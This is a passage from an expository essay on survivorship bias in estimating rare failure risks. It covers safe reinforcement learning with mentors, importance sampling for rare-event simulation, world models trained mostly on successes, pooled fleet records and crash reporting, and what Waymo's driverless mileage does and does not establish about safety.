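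Without the fear penalty, showing the network more of its past catastrophes made the program no better than an ordinary DQN. The danger network's output is a warning signal, not an estimate of the hazard. Half of its training examples come from the dangerous list, so it would put the danger at 50% for a crowd that always looked the same, however few trips were fatal.

Saunders and colleagues found further evidence of forgetting in Pong. Their program normally attempted a catastrophe about 1.2 times per 100 episodes. With learning switched off, the rate fell to 0.3, and it fell to zero when the program also stopped taking some actions at random. When the program stopped taking random actions but kept learning, the rate was 7.9. Continued learning therefore seems to have caused most of the attempts.

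Later work has examined which experiences a learner should keep. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that small replay buffers cause severe and unstable forgetting, while very large ones can slow learning by replaying outdated experience. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes parking tasks in which one algorithm kept its earlier skills as long as its buffer held enough old examples, while PPO, the algorithm from the coin-toss experiment, showed signs of forgetting after each change of task. *AdaMemento* (2024) describes a system that stores successful and failed runs in separate buffers. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues the research on fear as a signal that an agent generates for itself.

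The simplest way to protect a hazard estimate is to keep a permanent archive outside the learner, with separate counts for each route. If the robots made half of their 10,000 training trips through the crowd and half by the safe route, the combined counts would give a destruction frequency of 0.5%, which is wrong for both routes.

Collecting examples of failure early also helps. In Pong, the person overseeing the program saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations and collected 120 examples in about four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

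### Learning without a reset

Some failures cannot be reversed, so an agent cannot safely learn about them by trial and error. In an example from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, one of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, with nothing to show which is which.

Plaut and colleagues therefore give the agent a mentor. At each step the agent sees its situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving all T steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's own.

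The aim is for this total regret to approach zero as T grows. This is stricter than the field's usual aim of having the average loss per step approach zero, which an agent could meet while making one fatal mistake in a million steps. The fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help must also shrink.

No agent can meet both aims in general. Suppose, for example, that a robot will make a million trips spread evenly over 10,000 neighbourhoods. In each neighbourhood one of two routes is perfectly safe and the other has an average hazard of 1 in 40,000, and knowing the safe route in one neighbourhood doesn't help in the next. If the robot asks the mentor 1,000 times, it learns the safe route in at most 1,000 neighbourhoods and has to guess on at least 900,000 trips. About 450,000 of those guesses will be wrong, which leaves the robot roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving, whereas the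 mentor would be certain to survive.

The proof uses the same construction, with the number of neighbourhoods growing faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of trips. The agent then leaves most neighbourhoods unexplored but visits each one often enough for small risks to add up. Its regret approaches 1, the worst possible value.

The result changes if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn. Suppose the mentor avoids a street whenever the crowd exceeds a certain size. The robot can then use each answer to estimate that size, which helps it on every street. The formal condition limits the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension of the set of rules the mentor might be using. Both measure how hard a set of rules is to learn. The neighbourhood example breaks this condition because the mentor can have a separate answer for every neighbourhood.

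The agent must also be able to apply advice to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that the loss from using advice from one situation in another is at most proportional to the distance between them. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each rule the mentor might be following and reduces the weights of rules that contradict the mentor's answers. It usually follows a rule chosen according to those weights. It asks for help on a random sample of steps, and whenever the mentor has never recommended its chosen action in a similar enough situation. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the loss from each one. Together they make both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

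*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* adds the goal of earning reward and compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier work compares their rewards only in the situations the agent reaches, so an agent that has ruined its prospects can still count as performing perfectly. Under the stricter comparison, the paper proves that the average shortfall in reward per step and the rate of asking for help both approach zero. The main step is to show that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe, whatever the environment, will also earn nearly as much as the mentor.

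The agent may still need a lot of help. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions it asks in T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1, and about 530,000 if n is 10. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains an open problem. According to the paper, the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

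The mentor supplies knowledge that the agent could not have survived learning on its own. But the guarantees in both papers only compare the agent with the mentor. If the mentor had learned from survivors' logs and recommended the crowd route, a robot that copied the mentor perfectly would have zero regret but a 63% chance of being destroyed within 100 trips.

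## When simulation corrects the bias

A company can also simulate crashes, without destroying any robots, and keep the records from every one. A simulator needs rules for how the robot and its surroundings behave, and a probability for each thing that can go wrong. It can then estimate the probability of a fatal combination of these events, even if no surviving robot has a record of it.

### A crash that needs two faults

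Suppose a delivery robot crashes only if its brakes and its camera fail on the same trip. Each fault has a 1% probability per trip and the two are independent, so the probability of a crash is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Multiplication is enough to find the probability here, but a realistic simulator has thousands of variables, and nobody knows in advance which combinations cause a crash.

Plain simulation runs ordinary trips and counts the crashes. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the number of runs it needs to estimate a probability μ with a relative error ε:

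runs = (1 − μ) / (μ × ε²)

For a relative error of 10%, the two-fault crash needs 999,900 runs, of which about 100 end in a crash.

Importance sampling makes the faults more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose the analyst raises the probability of each fault to 30%. About 9% of runs now end in a crash, but each crash counts for less. Its weight is the true probability of what happened divided by the probability in the altered simulator, which is (0.01/0.3)², or 1/900. After N runs:

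estimate = (sum of the weights of the runs that crashed) / N

The expected value is 0.09 × 1/900, which is the correct 0.01%. The variance of the estimate is:

variance = (0.09 × (1/900)² − 0.0001²) / N

A relative error of 10% now takes 1,011 runs. The table shows how the number depends on the altered fault probability.

| Probability of each fault in the simulator | Runs that crash | Weight of each crash | Runs for a 10% error |
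|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (true value) | 0.01% | 1 | 999,900 |
| 10% | 1% | 1/100 | 9,900 |
| 30% | 9% | 1/900 | 1,011 |
| 50% | 25% | 1/2,500 | 300 |

If both faults occurred in every run, each crash would have a weight of 0.0001 and a single run would give the exact probability of a crash. Statisticians call the altered distribution the proposal. The ideal proposal produces only runs that crash, in proportion to their true probabilities, but building it would require already knowing the probability of a crash.

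The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every kind of crash that could happen. Even then, a small study can be badly wrong. Suppose black ice also causes a crash and occurs on 0.01% of trips, so the true hazard is 0.02%. The analyst doesn't know that ice matters, so she raises the two faults to 30% and leaves ice at 0.01%.

In 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that no ice appears, in which case she will estimate the hazard at about 0.01%, half its true value. If ice appears in a run without either fault, that crash has a weight of 2, which is 1,800 times the weight of the others, and raises her estimate to about 0.21%, ten times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. Under-coverage can make an estimate badly wrong even when the proposal produces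 many more failures than plain simulation.

### Methods that learn a proposal

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers developed several ways to find a good proposal automatically. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely for a program to learn what made it fall. But earlier versions of the agent had fallen often during training.

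The researchers trained a neural network on those earlier falls to predict f(x), the probability of failure from a starting position x. They then sampled starting positions with probability proportional to each position's true probability times √f(x), and reweighted the results. The method uses the failures of less capable agents, which a record of survivors would omit. It works poorly if the finished agent fails in different ways from its predecessors.

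Corso and colleagues instead let the proposal change what happens throughout a run. A controller had to keep a pendulum upright against random pushes, and failed in about two runs in 100,000. A second program learned which pushes to apply. Because it saw almost no failures at first, it counted the worst few runs as failures and gradually tightened the definition until only real failures counted.

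With 50,000 runs, plain simulation would produce about one failure, and its estimates were wrong by about 100% on average. The best versions of the new method were wrong by about 10%. A pendulum can fall left or right, and when the pushes could take any value, a version with a single proposal tended to find failures on only one side. It underestimated the probability of failure by about half. Using two proposals, one for each side, fixed this. Early tests with many-dimensional disturbances failed.

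Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, also treated the environment as an adversary. In a small grid world where the agent failed about 0.4% of the time, their method needed about a ninth as many time steps as plain simulation.

Driving is harder because a car can travel for hours without danger, and the uneventful data obscure the few informative moments. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which in one experiment discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The program learned when a nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre while the rest of the traffic drove normally. It received a penalty for each crash based on the crash's weight, so that training reduced the variance of the final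 estimate.

On a simulated two-lane highway, plain simulation needed about 190 million drives of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate with a 30% margin of error. Simulation with the trained traffic needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, whereas plain testing would have taken more than 20 million on each.

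Weights can become unstable in a long run because each is a product of one ratio for every step, so small variations accumulate. If the average square of each ratio is 1.01 and the steps are independent, the average square of the product after 1,000 steps is about 21,000. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, avoid the product by learning how much more often the original system visits each state than the altered one does. Their method gave smaller errors than the standard one when estimating the chance of overload in a pair of queues.

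Another remedy is to include ordinary runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) mixes the distribution of normal conditions into the proposal, which limits the weights. If 10% of runs come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. But the added runs are not directed toward failures. Corso and colleagues found that such a mixture did not help with the pendulum, possibly because the ordinary runs never contained a failure.

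Generative models can supply more flexible proposals. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several normalizing flows, which are neural networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators, and shows that steering it towards failures can amount to importance sampling. The weights are then based on the probabilities the diffusion model has learned, which may not be the true ones.

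An agent can also train on reweighted failures. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) trained a program to place backup copies of computing services in case a server failed. Their simulator made server failures more common than in reality, and weights in the learning rule corrected for this. They proved that the program still converges to the best policy for the true failure rate. Someone has to supply that rate, because it can't be learned from the simulator.

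### Finding a failure and measuring its probability

An engineer who wants to fix a robot may need only one example of a crash, but an owner deciding whether to deploy it needs to know the probability of one. The table gives the number of episodes Uesato and colleagues needed to find one failure, and to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% reliability.

| Task | Plain simulation | Learned predictor | Saving |
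|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find a failure | 1,000 | 5 | about 200 times |
| Driving: estimate the probability | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: find a failure | 110,000 | 33 | about 3,100 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The savings are much smaller for estimation than for search because the sample has to cover every important kind of failure, while a search can succeed even if it finds the same weak spot each time.

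A set of dangerous test scenes cannot give a crash rate on its own. If a robot crashes in five of 100 scenes that an engineer invented, this does not mean its crash rate is 5%, because the engineer decided how often each danger appeared. *TeraSim* (2025) criticizes simulators with predefined scenarios for this reason, and argues that a crash rate is meaningful only if the simulated traffic has the same statistics as real traffic.

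Some recent simulators produce rare events without estimating how rare they are. Waymo (2026) describes a model that generates camera and laser-sensor data for scenes its cars have never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. Waymo notes that a simulator trained only on its own road data would learn from limited experience, so it built the model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a large and varied set of videos. The generated scenes can reveal weaknesses in the driving software, but Waymo gives no probabilities for them. The training videos would be a poor source for those probabilities, since elephants are presumably much more common in videos than on American roads.

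### Simulators built from survivors' logs

The robot company could take its fault rates from survivors' logs, and in the two-fault example this works well. The only missing trips are those on which both faults occurred, so the logs show each fault on 0.99% of trips instead of 1%. A simulator that treats the faults as independent will estimate the hazard at 0.0098%, only 2% too low. The logs contain no crashes, but the engineers have programmed the simulator to treat the combination as fatal.

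A simulator that copied the combinations in the logs would never produce the two faults together, so it would estimate the hazard at zero. The analyst has to assume instead that the faults are independent, but the trips that would have tested this assumption directly are missing. Suppose each fault occurs only in cold weather, which affects 10% of trips, and then has an independent 10% probability. Each fault still occurs on 1% of all trips, but both occur together on 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if they were independent across all trips.

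The fault rates can also be wrong. Suppose thieves take half the robots that break down with either fault, along with their logs. The remaining logs then show each fault about half as often as it occurs. With both rates halved, the simulator's estimate for the two-fault crash falls to a quarter of the true value. If the crash needed three such faults, the estimate would fall to an eighth. Extra runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

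In the extreme case, the simulator's rules exclude accidents altogether. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) ran the same driving program through 5 million short drives in each of two simulators. The program had no accidents in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator designed to be accident-free, and 276 in a simulator based on recorded human driving.

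By the rule of three, the 5 million accident-free drives in SUMO would rule out an accident rate above about 1 in 1.7 million. The rate in the other simulator was about 1 in 18,000. The difference shows how much a simulated safety record can depend on the simulator, though neither figure was measured on real roads.

Recorded driving does not guarantee the right crash rate either, because serious events are rare in it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) therefore adjusts the probabilities of human errors until the simulated crash types match real crash statistics. The method assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to how often people make it.

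This assumption would fail if a crash required two faults at once. If the robot simulator used half the true rate for each fault, its crash estimate would be a quarter of the true value, and multiplying both rates by four to compensate would make the estimate four times too high. The method repeats its adjustments, so it may correct such errors. It also needs crash statistics from outside the recordings.

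*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares its simulated crashes with real ones across 16 crash types and finds a closer match than two earlier generators. The simulated crashes are therefore more representative, but the mix of types does not determine how many crashes happen per mile.

An event left out of a simulator has zero probability there, and importance sampling cannot raise it. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates have the same expected value as plain runs of their own traffic simulator. They cite a standard six-layer description of driving conditions but model mainly two layers, the road layout and moving objects. Bad weather, for example, could not cause a crash in those tests, though they suggest adding it with more data.

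*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving. A simulator creates false confidence if it is easier than real driving and false alarms if it is harder. Earlier studies found that failures in simulation may only partly carry over to physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same system.

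Of the 235 studies, 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 used more than one of the four main kinds of measure, which cover sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator could therefore produce realistic camera images without anyone having shown that its crash rate was right.

### World models that have seen few failures

A world model learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action, so engineers do not have to write the rules by hand. It must also learn from those recordings how things go wrong. The driving models described earlier are world models, and they generated collisions in only about a tenth of real accident scenes.

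In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot world models could recognise actions that fail. They altered successful sequences of actions, for example by weakening the robot's grip or releasing an object too early. They then ran each altered sequence in a physics simulator or on a real arm to see whether it failed.

In one set of tasks, a world model trained further on its standard data predicted failure for only 20% of the sequences that failed and 31% of those that succeeded, so its predictions were almost useless for telling the two apart. After training on the altered sequences and their real outcomes, it predicted failure for 70% of the failures and 38% of the successes. On a physical arm, the share of failures that the model represented as closer to success fell from 90% to 33%.

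The repaired model would still measure a small hazard poorly. If it kept those rates for a robot that failed on 1% of tasks, it would predict failure on about 38% of tasks, and about 98% of these predictions would be false alarms.

A model that predicts failure too often can look accurate if researchers check only the failures. In another set of tasks, the model predicted success for just 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes. Training on failures made by altering successful runs helped the model distinguish success from failure much better than training on the same number of ordinary failures, probably because the altered runs show how a different action from the same starting point changes the result.

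*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) found a similar bias in a model of a surgical robot. When its additional training used only successful attempts, the model often showed the robot succeeding when it should have failed. Adding failed attempts reduced the bias in its estimated success rates from 0.325 to 0.140. The version trained without failures still ranked control programs nearly as well, so a correct ranking is little evidence that the estimated risk is correct.

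*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) provides some evidence that simulation can correct the bias. Its world model, Prophet, was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, yet it generated realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. Prophet may have learned about such failures from its earlier training, however, and the realistic failures it generates may not occur at realistic rates.

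World models have particular trouble with the point at which a robot begins to fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with reference runs in conventional simulators and on a real humanoid robot. In the conventional simulators, they looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that sharply reduced the robot's success rate. In one group of tests, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the size of the change. An owner who relied on such a model could send the robot into conditions just beyond its abilities.

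Developers increasingly collect failures on purpose. *ProWorld* (2026) takes failures from a physics simulator because successful demonstrations contain few mistakes. This fills the gap in the data, but the world model can predict failure only as accurately as the physics that engineers wrote into the simulator allows.

### Evidence from outside the record

Before relying on a simulator's hazard estimate, the company needs independent evidence for the fault rates and for what happens when the faults occur. Both kinds of evidence have to come from sources that keep their data when a robot is destroyed.

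The company could estimate the fault rates by testing brakes and cameras on a bench, where a failure destroys nothing else. It would need about 20,000 trials of each part to estimate the two-fault hazard with a 10% relative error. Counting crashes directly would take about a million real trips and wreck about 100 robots. Running more simulations would not reduce the 10% error from the bench tests. The company would also have to test the parts together in cold, heat and rain, because separate tests cannot show whether the faults are independent.

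To check the physics, the company could disable the brakes and camera of some robots on a closed track. If it tested 20 robots and all of them crashed, it could be 95% confident that losing both was fatal at least 86% of the time. It should also compare the simulator's predictions with crashes that were not used to build or adjust it. If the simulator predicts safe arrival for robots that actually crashed, its low hazard estimate is not evidence of safety.

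## When pooling data across agents corrects the bias

The owner of a fleet of robots usually outlasts any one of them, so the owner can collect evidence that no single robot could survive to report. The pooled record gives each robot's hazard correctly if the owner recovers the destroyed robots' data or at least counts those robots, all the robots face similar hazards, and they fail independently.

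### Counting the missing

As with Wald's bombers, the depot can estimate the hazard without a single crash log. If N robots set out, S of them return after n trips each, and the hazard is constant:

estimated hazard = 1 − (S/N)^(1/n)

The depot's earlier estimate of 1%, based on 366 of 1,000 robots surviving 100 trips, is almost as precise as one from the full record. Its standard error is 0.041 percentage points, compared with 0.040 for the full record. The crash logs can still help determine what destroyed the robots and whether the hazard changed over the 100 trips.

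A single count cannot show whether the hazard changed between trips. If worn brakes raise the hazard from 0.5% to 1.5% after 50 trips, as in the earlier example, about 366 robots will remain after 100 trips, the same number as under a constant 1% hazard. A second count after 50 trips would distinguish the two cases, because 778 robots would remain instead of 605.

The formula also treats every missing robot as destroyed. If the company had sold 100 of the missing robots before their first trip, the true estimate would be 0.9%. Investment funds also disappear for different reasons. Of the 725 vanished funds that Carhart and colleagues studied, 258 closed and 417 merged with other funds. The closed funds trailed similar funds by 0.45 percentage points a month, and the merged ones by only 0.19. Another 36 left the sample involuntarily, and their returns were about average.

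Carhart and colleagues could find no returns for 53 of the vanished funds, often because the funds were too small to appear in any published source. They warn that comparing survivors with this incomplete record probably understates survivorship bias.

The owner also has to list the robots before they set out. Hedge funds can start reporting returns long after they launch, as Stambaugh points out, so funds that fail early may never appear on a list. An owner who registered each robot only after its tenth trip would list 904 robots instead of 1,000 and learn nothing about dangers that strike early.

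### Flight recorders and crash reports

Airliners carry flight recorders, which store instrument readings and cockpit sound in casings built to survive a crash. Lost aircraft can be counted even if their recorders are never found. When Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014, years of searching failed to locate its recorders, but people still knew that it had taken off and not landed. A delivery robot could protect its data more cheaply by transmitting its log during each trip instead of uploading it at the depot.

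The law can also require companies to report failures. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required this for automated vehicles since 2021. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, named companies must report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. They have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag goes off.

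Under earlier rules, a manufacturer did not have to report even a fatal crash unless someone had already alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

The current order still depends on companies finding out about crashes. Most cars with driver-assistance systems belong to private owners, and some cannot send crash data to the manufacturer. Suppose two manufacturers' fleets each have 100 reportable crashes. One manufacturer learns of 90 through a data link, while the other hears about 30 from customers. The second manufacturer's cars will look three times as safe. NHTSA warns that such differences in access to crash data may make its data unrepresentative.

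Until 2025, a company with no crashes to report in a given month had to file a report saying so. NHTSA dropped this requirement to reduce paperwork. A month without a report can now mean that there were no crashes, that the company did not know about one, or that it failed to report one.

Companies also don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's data therefore contain crashes but no trips, the reverse of the survivors' logs at the depot. Without the distance, a growing fleet can look increasingly dangerous. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile fell.

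### Companies that learn from surviving companies

Managers often learn by studying other companies, and most of the companies they can observe are survivors. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) argues that this can make risky practices look profitable even if they are unrelated to performance among all the companies that started.

Suppose 1,000 companies follow a cautious practice and each earns 5. Another 1,000 follow a risky practice; half of them earn 25 and half lose 15, so their average is also 5. The companies that lose money close. A manager who studies the survivors will find cautious companies earning 5 and risky companies earning 25.

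According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, because a persuasive founder can spend more of other people's money on a bad idea.

Counting the missing companies is less useful than counting missing robots, because a manager who knew that 500 risky companies had closed would still need to know how much they had lost. If each lost 15, the two practices are equally profitable, but if each lost 30, the risky practice loses 2.5 on average.

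Even a manager with good records of failures may misread them. Denrell told Krakovsky that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly.

An observer can sometimes learn from the number of missing reports. Hirshleifer and Plotkin (2021), in *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits*, model companies that decide in turn whether to try a risky project. Each company sees some of the earlier results and is more likely to see successes than failures.

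For example, suppose the project succeeds 60% of the time if conditions are good and 40% if they are bad, and the two are equally likely at first. Later companies learn of 90% of successes but only 30% of failures. Conditions are bad, and 50 companies have tried the project. On average, 20 succeed and 30 fail, so the next company learns of 18 successes and 9 failures.

If it takes these reports at face value, it will be 97% sure that conditions are good. If it also knows that 23 results are missing, and how often each kind of result goes unreported, it will be only 4% sure. A reported success is the same evidence as it would be if every result were public. The correction comes entirely from the missing results. A result has a 46% chance of going missing in bad conditions and a 34% chance in good ones.

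Hirshleifer and Plotkin show that when companies ignore the missing reports, they may keep adopting a bad project forever. If every result were visible, they would eventually abandon it.

### Robots with different hazards

Even a complete record can mislead if the robots face different hazards. Suppose half of a fleet of 1,000 robots face a 2% hazard on each trip and the other half face none, but the owner cannot tell them apart. A new robot has a 1% chance of destruction on its first trip. After 100 trips, about 66 at-risk robots remain, along with all 500 safe ones. The survivors' average hazard on their next trip is 66/566 × 2%, or about 0.23%.

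| Trips completed | Share of survivors in danger | Average hazard on the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.23% |
| 200 | 1.7% | 0.03% |

The 0.23% figure is accurate for the survivors but too low for newcomers. If the owner used it to plan a second fleet of 1,000, they would forecast 209 losses over 100 trips but lose about 434.

The first fleet attempts about 71,700 trips and loses 434 robots, so averaging over the full record gives a hazard of 0.6% per trip, which is too high for the survivors and too low for new robots. To correct this, the owner needs to keep separate figures for first trips, second trips and so on, and compare each robot with others at the same stage.

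None of the robots has become safer, but the falling hazard could also persuade the owner that robots improve with practice. The fleet loses 318 robots in the first 50 trips and 116 in the next 50, and a fleet whose robots did learn from experience could produce the same numbers. The owner cannot distinguish these two cases by measuring one robot's hazard repeatedly, because a robot can be destroyed only once.

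Replacing destroyed robots could help distinguish dangerous districts from defective robots. An identical new robot sent to a district where one was destroyed will face a 2% hazard if the danger comes from the district, but a 1% hazard if it comes from defects in particular robots.

In this example, the longer a robot has survived, the safer it is likely to be. But *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) describes a simple model, in which performance is a mixture of skill and noise, where the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall as selection continues.

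### One event that destroys the whole fleet

Suppose 1,000 robots operate for ten years and nothing destroys them. If their failures are independent, the owner has 10,000 robot-years of evidence, and the 95% upper bound on the hazard is about 0.03% a year. But for an event that would destroy them all together, such as a flood at the only depot, the fleet has provided only ten years of evidence. The bound is then:

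1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26% a year

Engineers call this kind of event a common-cause failure. Adding robots does not lower the upper bound on its probability. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a flood is below 1% a year, the owner would need 299 years without one, whether the fleet had ten robots or a million. Ten fleets at separate depots with independent flood risks would provide the same evidence in about 30 years.

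A record that includes some losses can be just as misleading. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance a year of being destroyed on its own, and there is also a 1% chance a year of a flood that destroys every robot. There is a 90% chance that no flood comes in ten years. If none comes, the owner will have recorded about ten losses and will estimate the hazard at 0.1% a year, when it is 1.1%. Although the record includes every destroyed robot, it is still a survivor-only record with respect to floods, because the whole fleet has survived that risk.

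Partial dependence also reduces the value of a large fleet. If the failures of any two robots in the same year have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating the average hazard, N robots are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 1%, a fleet of 1,000 robots provides about as much information as 91 independent robots, and a fleet of any size provides no more than 100 independent robots would.

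Shared software makes pooling both more useful and more dangerous. Robots that run the same program are likely to have similar hazards, so one robot's crash is good evidence about the others, but they also have the same faults. If every robot misjudges the speed of bicycles, the robots will crash at different times, and the owner can correct the fault after the first few crashes. But there will be no early crashes to learn from if a calendar error makes every robot fail on the same date, or if an attacker sends them all the same command at once.

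Copies of one AI model raise a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 copies each handle the same 100 test situations without a serious failure. If they all respond alike, the tester has 100 independent trials, not 100,000, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in new situations is 2.95% instead of 0.003%. If the responses vary at random, the extra runs can reveal rare failures in those 100 situations, but they provide no evidence about situations the tester left out.

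### What Waymo's miles establish

Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven a combined 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The published rates imply about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

The difference is too large for chance to explain, even though three crashes is a small count. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and its upper end is only about 15% of the human figure. The total could still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious crashes and marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report. For crashes in general, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about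 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together because a count of serious injuries alone would make a system look safe if it killed people instead of injuring them. This problem is closely related to survivorship bias. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference.

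The table shows what 271.3 million miles could establish, depending on how many of the three crashes were fatal.

| Fatal crashes | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing a lower rate with 95% confidence takes about 275 million miles without a death, so Waymo's record would fall just short even with no fatal crashes. The comparison is rough, because the human figure covers deaths on all American roads, while Waymo's figures cover crashes on city streets and exclude freeways.

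Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million every three months. At that pace, the total would pass 435 million miles in spring 2027. That is the distance required if there had been one death.

There are also reasons to expect fewer deaths. The robotaxis do not drink or get distracted, and Waymo designs them to obey speed limits. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about mistakes human drivers make, but records of human crashes cannot include a kind of crash that only automated software would cause.

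The pooled figures also combine places with different risks. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The reduction compared with human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Quartz notes that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. The average for the existing fleet could be wrong for a robotaxi introduced in a snowy city.

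The risk of a failure that affects every car at once has to be estimated from years of operation rather than miles driven. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Six years without such a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 39% on its annual probability, and the 271.3 million miles driven would not lower that bound.

Waymo is also a survivor among robotaxi developers. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. General Motors stopped funding robotaxi work at its subsidiary Cruise in 2024, the year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. An analyst need not correct Waymo's own crash rate for this if the companies' risks are unrelated, but should include all three companies when estimating the safety of robotaxis in general.

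### When the software changes

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo combines them because dividing the data would leave each version with too few miles for a reliable comparison. If ten versions had each driven a tenth of the distance without a death, the upper bound for each would be about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

Combining records from different versions can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version had serious crashes at ten times the fleet's average rate, or about half the human rate. It would have a 33% chance of driving its first 10 million miles without a serious crash. If it had one serious crash in those miles, the pooled record would go from three crashes in 271 million miles to four in 281 million, still 93% below the human rate.

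Waymo says that recent versions of its software account for a growing share of its miles, and that it tests each new version before release. Evidence about the safety of a newly released version has to come mostly from those tests. Miles driven by older versions are less informative the more the update changed the software's behaviour, and we cannot tell from crash statistics alone how much it changed.

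An update can also leave an old fault in place. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin had driven past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing. The recall filing reported no collisions. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software on 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked.

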